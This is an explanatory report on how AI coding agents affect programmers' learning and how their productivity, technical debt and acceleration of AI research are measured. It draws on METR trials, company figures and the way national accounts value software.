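The trial is much weaker evidence about long-term judgement. It covered about an hour's work with one library, and the quiz came straight afterwards, so it can't show what either group would know after a year. Writing the code by hand may also be better preparation for a quiz about that code. But the participants used a chat assistant, and they might learn even less from an agent that carries out the whole task.

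How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who had it write the code or repeatedly fix their errors generally did badly on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain things did about as well as people without AI. But participants chose their own approach, and the ones who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

A trial in Turkish high schools avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the type of help at random. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), gave some mathematics students an ordinary chatbot and others a tutor version that offered hints prepared with teachers. Both groups did much better on practice problems than students without AI. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one, while students who had used the tutor version did about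 as well as those who had never had one. School mathematics is very different from software design, but this is good evidence that the harm comes from letting AI supply the answers and that a different set-up can largely prevent it.

### Learning by directing agents

A more optimistic view is that juniors will learn judgement faster with agents because they will get to use it sooner. Someone who would once have spent two years on small fixes could now decide in their first month how a whole feature should work. Agents also make it quicker to compare designs. A junior could have one agent put the clinic's cancellation rule in the booking module and another put it in billing, then apply the same five later changes to both versions and see which is easier to work with. In an afternoon, they could learn what might otherwise take a year to learn about that decision, although they would have to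 invent the changes and might not think of the rural clinic.

Direct evidence for this is thin. In the Microsoft survey described earlier, about a third of developers said that AI helped them understand or learn things faster, but nobody tested what they had learned. People can easily mistake a clear explanation for their own understanding. The Turkish students did far better in practice sessions with the chatbot, and anyone who saw only those scores would have concluded that it was helping them learn.

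Programmers have stopped needing some skills before. Few now write the low-level instructions that a processor runs, because compilers produce them reliably, and software has not obviously suffered. If agents become equally reliable at debugging, a beginner's poor score on a debugging quiz won't matter much. But an agent usually starts from a request that leaves a lot open, whereas a compiler starts from an exact description of what the program should do, so somebody has to notice when the agent has filled the gaps badly. It is not known how much of a programmer's old training that requires.

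To learn whether directing agents teaches new programmers to judge designs as well as writing code does, researchers would need to follow two groups for a year or more, one directing agents from the start and one writing much of its own code first. They could then ask both groups to review unfamiliar designs and compare their assessments with how much work those designs had caused. Meanwhile, few employers have much reason to pay for the slower training, because programmers produce less while they practise writing code by hand, and another company can hire them once they are trained.

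## How the productivity of AI-assisted software work is measured

### Developers' estimates and timed trials

Asking programmers is the easiest way to find out whether AI makes them faster, but their answers can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to speed them up, as Fortune reports, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut their time by about 20%.

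That trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than today's. METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. AI cut the returning developers' time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. It cut the new developers' time by an estimated 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, both results are consistent with AI having no effect on how long the work took.

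METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would require them to do half their tasks without it. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours on their own.

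Leaving out tasks of this sort can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total time by 32%, from 56 hours to 38. If the developer withholds the last task, the trial will show no effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work the slower way, without AI.

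Agents also make it hard to time the work. A developer who starts two agents on separate tasks and waits three hours for both may record six hours of work. Some developers said that the quality of the finished code also differed between the two conditions, so the trial did not always compare times for the same product. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concludes that newer models speed developers up materially but that its trial method has become unreliable. METR seems right that developers are faster, though the evidence now depends partly on their own accounts.

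The gains reported in those accounts have grown much larger. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed in late 2025 put their productivity gain at 50%. By March 2026, the median estimate in a company survey was that AI multiplied output by four, and more recently staff have informally put the figure at about twelve. Models improved a great deal over this period, so a rise is plausible. But the questions differed, and the 2025 trial gives little reason to trust the exact numbers.

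Benchmarks alone can't show how much AI speeds up software work. METR points out that to turn a time horizon into a speed-up, researchers would need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing the rest of the code by hand.

### Lines, commits and tokens

Companies can count code without surveying developers. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing it. These figures measure AI's share of the code, which could have risen from 25% to 75% whether Google's software output stayed the same or grew tenfold.

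The number of lines of code per person measures how much code is produced. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When people typed every line, the effort gave them a reason not to write useless ones. An agent can write a hundred more lines at very little cost. Commit counts are also unreliable, because an agent can save its work after every small step or only at the end.

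Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tries to work out what the eightfold rise means for research output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The simplest version of his model combines code with everything else a researcher does, such as thinking and planning experiments:

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

Here $M$ is the increase in code, $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and $U$ is the increase in their total output. With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, total output rises about 2.8-fold.

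The implied rise in output barely depends on how well extra code can substitute for the other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers should spend their freed time on other things. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding far faster, which would free still more time. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the model implies that AI makes coding 23 times as fast, that researchers spend only 17% of their time on it, and that output rises 2.75-fold. At an elasticity of 2, coding is less than five times as fast, takes up 83% of their time, and output rises 2.91-fold.

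At an elasticity of 0.3, researchers would be coding 114 times as fast and spending 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa considers this implausible and infers that the elasticity is at least about 0.5. The study of open-source developers described earlier estimated a similar elasticity at 0.25. Both estimates could be right, because they concern different inputs and very different workplaces. But Kwa's lower limit also depends on the extra code being roughly as valuable as code used to be.

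That is the weakest assumption in the calculation. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code is equally padded, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold. Kwa's more detailed model, in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, then gives a 1.84- to 2.08-fold increase in output. People also use AI for work they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page to view the links between a project's tasks and redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single check.

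The model assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way most helps their research, although some may write more code because it has become fun. Kwa still thinks the most likely figure is about 2.5. A commenter on Kwa's post describes another way that a team can produce much more code but little more value. The commenter's team can test product ideas faster but finds good ones about as often as before, and measuring output in lines would include the code for every failed idea.

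Activity counts become even worse measures of productivity when they are used as targets. VibecodedThis reports in *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* that Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of employees' token use after people gamed it. Because the company pays for tokens, the leaderboard ranked people by how much they spent.

### Counting a project's hours

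Somebody who wants to know whether AI saves work has to add up all the work, including the part that comes later. Suppose AI saves the clinic's programmer six hours of writing on a change. Review takes an hour longer, and the code is slightly tangled, which adds half an hour to each of the next ten changes. The net saving is

$$6 - 1 - 10 \times 0.5 = 0$$

hours. What the clinic believes about AI depends on when it stops counting.

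| Counting stops when | Hours saved |
|---|---:|
| The programmer has written the code | 6 |
| Review is finished | 5 |
| Four later changes are finished | 3 |
| Ten later changes are finished | 0 |

The clinic loses time if nobody tidies the code and it keeps slowing later work, but saves time if the code drops out of use after four changes. The half-hour delay per change is only an assumption, and in the maintenance experiments described earlier, agents did not clearly need more effort to work on code that had passed all its earlier tests. If the delay were six minutes per change, the clinic would save four hours.

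Suppose the team writes every change with AI. In clean code, a change takes 12 hours by hand and 7 with AI. Each AI-written change adds half an hour to each of the next ten changes, whether those are written by hand or with AI. A trial like METR's would compare the second and third columns of this table.

| Change | With AI | By hand, in the same code | By hand, in code that AI never touched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
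| 1st | 7 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 6th | 9.5 hours | 14.5 hours | 12 hours |
| 11th and later | 12 hours | 17 hours | 12 hours |

The trial correctly measures a saving of five hours on every change, but from the 11th change on, the team works no faster than before it had AI. The trial doesn't detect this because old AI-written code slows down tasks done with AI and tasks done without it equally. Developers would be right to refuse to work without AI at that point, since the next change would take them 17 hours by hand and 12 with AI.

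Over the first ten changes, the team saves 27.5 hours compared with a team that never used AI. If it then gives up AI, it loses the same 27.5 hours over the next ten changes. The early saving works like a loan, and it may be a good one if the hours saved let the clinic open its booking system a month earlier.

These calculations count every hour equally, although an hour of a scarce reviewer's time costs the clinic far more than an extra half-hour of an agent's time.

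### Measuring progress at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Studying AI companies avoids some of these problems. They use agents more heavily than almost anyone, and their main product is a model whose abilities outsiders can test. If agents make a company's staff more productive, its models should improve faster.

METR had unusual access to one such company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the assessment in detail.

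The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) Including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later growth look faster than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other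 companies' models.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. That is understandable, but it means that readers cannot check much of this and largely have to trust METR on the 80% estimate.

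Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the rate of progress would require much more than doubling the researchers' productivity. She is at METR but did not work on the assessment.

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power grows as usual, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
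2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure might have to be about ten.

This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report, but a different assumption gives a very different answer. Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which overall progress rises with researchers' productivity to the power of 0.55. Doubling progress would then take

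$$2^{1/0.55} \approx 3.5$$

times the productivity. So one measurement of the models can imply that researchers are three and a half times as productive, or ten times. The agreement with the staff's own estimates isn't much help in choosing between them, given how such estimates did in 2025.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, even though AI generates three-quarters of Google's new code. The report adds that AI is automating some components of this work but that humans remain involved.

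In late November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This needn't contradict the October finding, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab could need a lot of help from AI just to keep up its old pace. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking in an interview, and "a major factor" is a much vaguer claim than the report's.

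The two companies may also differ in how much work they have handed to agents, and Anthropic may have gone further. An outside organisation assessed Anthropic by comparing two periods of its history, while Google assessed itself. Even if the true acceleration at both were 1.4, one analyst could easily report a speed-up and another no significant change.

An index of models' abilities, such as AECI, is better than line counts at detecting bad judgement. If a lab's agents wrote a lot of tangled research code, or its researchers wasted experiments on poor ideas, its models would eventually improve more slowly. The index would reflect some of that slowdown, whereas a count of merged code would rise anyway.

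But the index does not measure whose judgement was good. If agents ran experiments ten times as fast while people chose every experiment, the models would still improve faster. That seems to be roughly what was happening in the spring. According to the documentation for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, quoted by Kwa, the acceleration was in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". By October, according to Bot Mutiny, METR still found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

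The assessment also measures the resulting models on well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far performance on these tasks carries over to wider abilities. If Anthropic's models got twice as good at passing tests each year but no better at design, the estimate would hardly change. The results are therefore good evidence that software work can speed up research, but weak evidence about the judgement gap.

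### Software in national statistics

Most software comes from organisations whose output is much harder to test than a model. To measure AI's effect across all of them, economists use the national accounts, the statistics behind gross domestic product (GDP). Statisticians can record what a clinic pays for a booking system, but if the clinic's own programmers write it, they have to estimate its value because there is no sale price.

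The *System of National Accounts*, the international standard, treats software that a firm writes for its own long-term use as investment. It recommends valuing this software at the price similar software would sell for or, if that price can't be estimated well, at the cost of producing it. Few firms sell anything much like their internal systems, so statisticians mostly use cost, which is mainly programmers' pay.

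Measuring software output by spending works tolerably when a given amount of pay buys a stable amount of software. Suppose a system takes 1,000 hours to write at $100 an hour, for a total of $100,000. If AI agents cut this to 400 hours plus $5,000 in fees, the same system costs $45,000. Statisticians adjust for changing prices by dividing spending by a price index, so measured output depends on the index.

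| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recorded spending | $100,000 | $45,000 |
| Real investment, if the index follows hourly pay and other input prices | $100,000 | $45,000 |
| Real investment, if the index follows the cost of an equivalent system | $100,000 | $100,000 |

With the first kind of index, investment falls by 55% even though the clinic gets the same software. If the clinic spends the full $100,000 and gets more than twice as much software, real investment stays flat. The method measures output by the inputs that went into it, so it cannot show that programmers have become more productive at writing their firm's own systems. Statisticians can add an adjustment for rising productivity, but they need to know how large it should be, which brings back the problems of timing developers and counting lines.

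The gain may still show up somewhere else. If the new system helps the clinic treat more patients with the same staff, the clinic's output per hour rises. But that happens later, and the national figures don't link it to the software.

Software that firms sell has a price, but its quality keeps changing. Say a booking service raises its monthly fee from $500 to $550 and adds text reminders that make it worth 20% more to clinics. Adjusted for quality, the price has fallen 8%, from $500 to about $458. Statisticians must estimate that 20%, and visible features are easier to value than code that is easy to change. If a seller uses agents to add features quickly and ends up with code that is hard to change, the price index may fall and measured real output may rise. The problem would appear only when later versions were late or expensive.

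Depreciation, the estimated loss of an asset's value each year, should in principle capture some of this. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has long used a rate of 33% a year for software that firms write themselves. A $100,000 system is then worth $67,000 after one year and about $45,000 after two. But this standard rate does not change when a particular firm's code loses value faster. If a clinic had to throw out such a system after two years, the official estimates would still include about $45,000 for it.

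When a clinic replaces a software system, the replacement counts as new investment. GDP is "gross" because it does not subtract depreciation, so a clinic that rewrites a bad system every two years adds more to it than one whose good system lasts for six. Routine repairs count as a running cost. Statisticians generally can't observe how each programmer divides the week, so they assume what share of the time goes into new software. If AI agents shifted that time towards fixing old code, statisticians using the same assumptions could count repairs as investment.

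Measured productivity can also lag behind a useful technology for reasons unrelated to code quality. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce $10 million a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning how it works. Output drops to $9 million with the same staff, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The firm has built something valuable, but the accounts don't count most such reorganisation as investment. When the redesign later raises output, measured productivity jumps, and the statistics overstate the improvement because they leave out the cost of the redesign.

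Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Earlier computer hardware and software also came with large unrecorded investments. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) estimates that counting them would have put American productivity 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017.

Technical debt would have the opposite effect, because the accounts record the extra output now but no liability for the later cost. Firms adopting agents may well be reorganising their work and running up technical debt at the same time. A weak national productivity figure for 2026 could therefore mean that large gains are coming, and a strong one could include savings that later costs will offset.

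The size of the software sector limits what either figure can show. If the software that firms write for themselves were 1% of GDP and the statistics missed a 30% rise in it, measured GDP would be 0.3% too low. That error is noticeable next to productivity growth of 1% or 2% a year, but ordinary revisions and a change in the business cycle could easily hide it.

### Measures that would show delayed costs

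A large company could fairly easily make some of the most useful measurements. For example, it could add up the hours spent on all its new features, including review, repairs and the extra time that later changes took, and divide the total by the number of those features still in use a year later. Features that nobody used or that needed constant fixing would raise the average. Engineers might not record their hours accurately, especially when running several agents, but even rough figures would account for more of the time spent than a count of pull requests.

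An experiment could separate AI's effect from everything else that changes in a year. METR is considering trials that assign whole developers, rather than single tasks, to work with or without AI. It expects these trials to be less precise and more people to refuse to take part. They also wouldn't solve the problem in the clinic example if both groups worked in the same code. To solve it, a company would have to assign whole codebases, with separate teams, to be developed with or without AI, and follow them long enough for old changes to affect new ones.

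A company could then compare the two kinds of trial. In the example, agents save five hours per change in a trial of single tasks, but in a trial of whole codebases they save five hours at first and none by the 11th change. The difference between the two results is the time that using agents adds to later work. Few companies have enough similar codebases for a precise result, and few teams would now agree to spend a year without agents, so a company might instead compare light use with heavy use, or strict review of AI-written code with quick approval.

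A cheaper method doesn't require any team to give up AI. Every three months, a company could save a copy of its code and have the same agent make the same set of small changes to each copy, such as adding a new kind of appointment. If the agent needs more and more computing, or fails more often, the code is becoming harder to change, although some of that may be because the product has grown. The company could then repeat the test with its newest agent. If the old agent keeps getting slower while the newest one gets faster, the debt is real, but improvements in the models are outweighing it for now.
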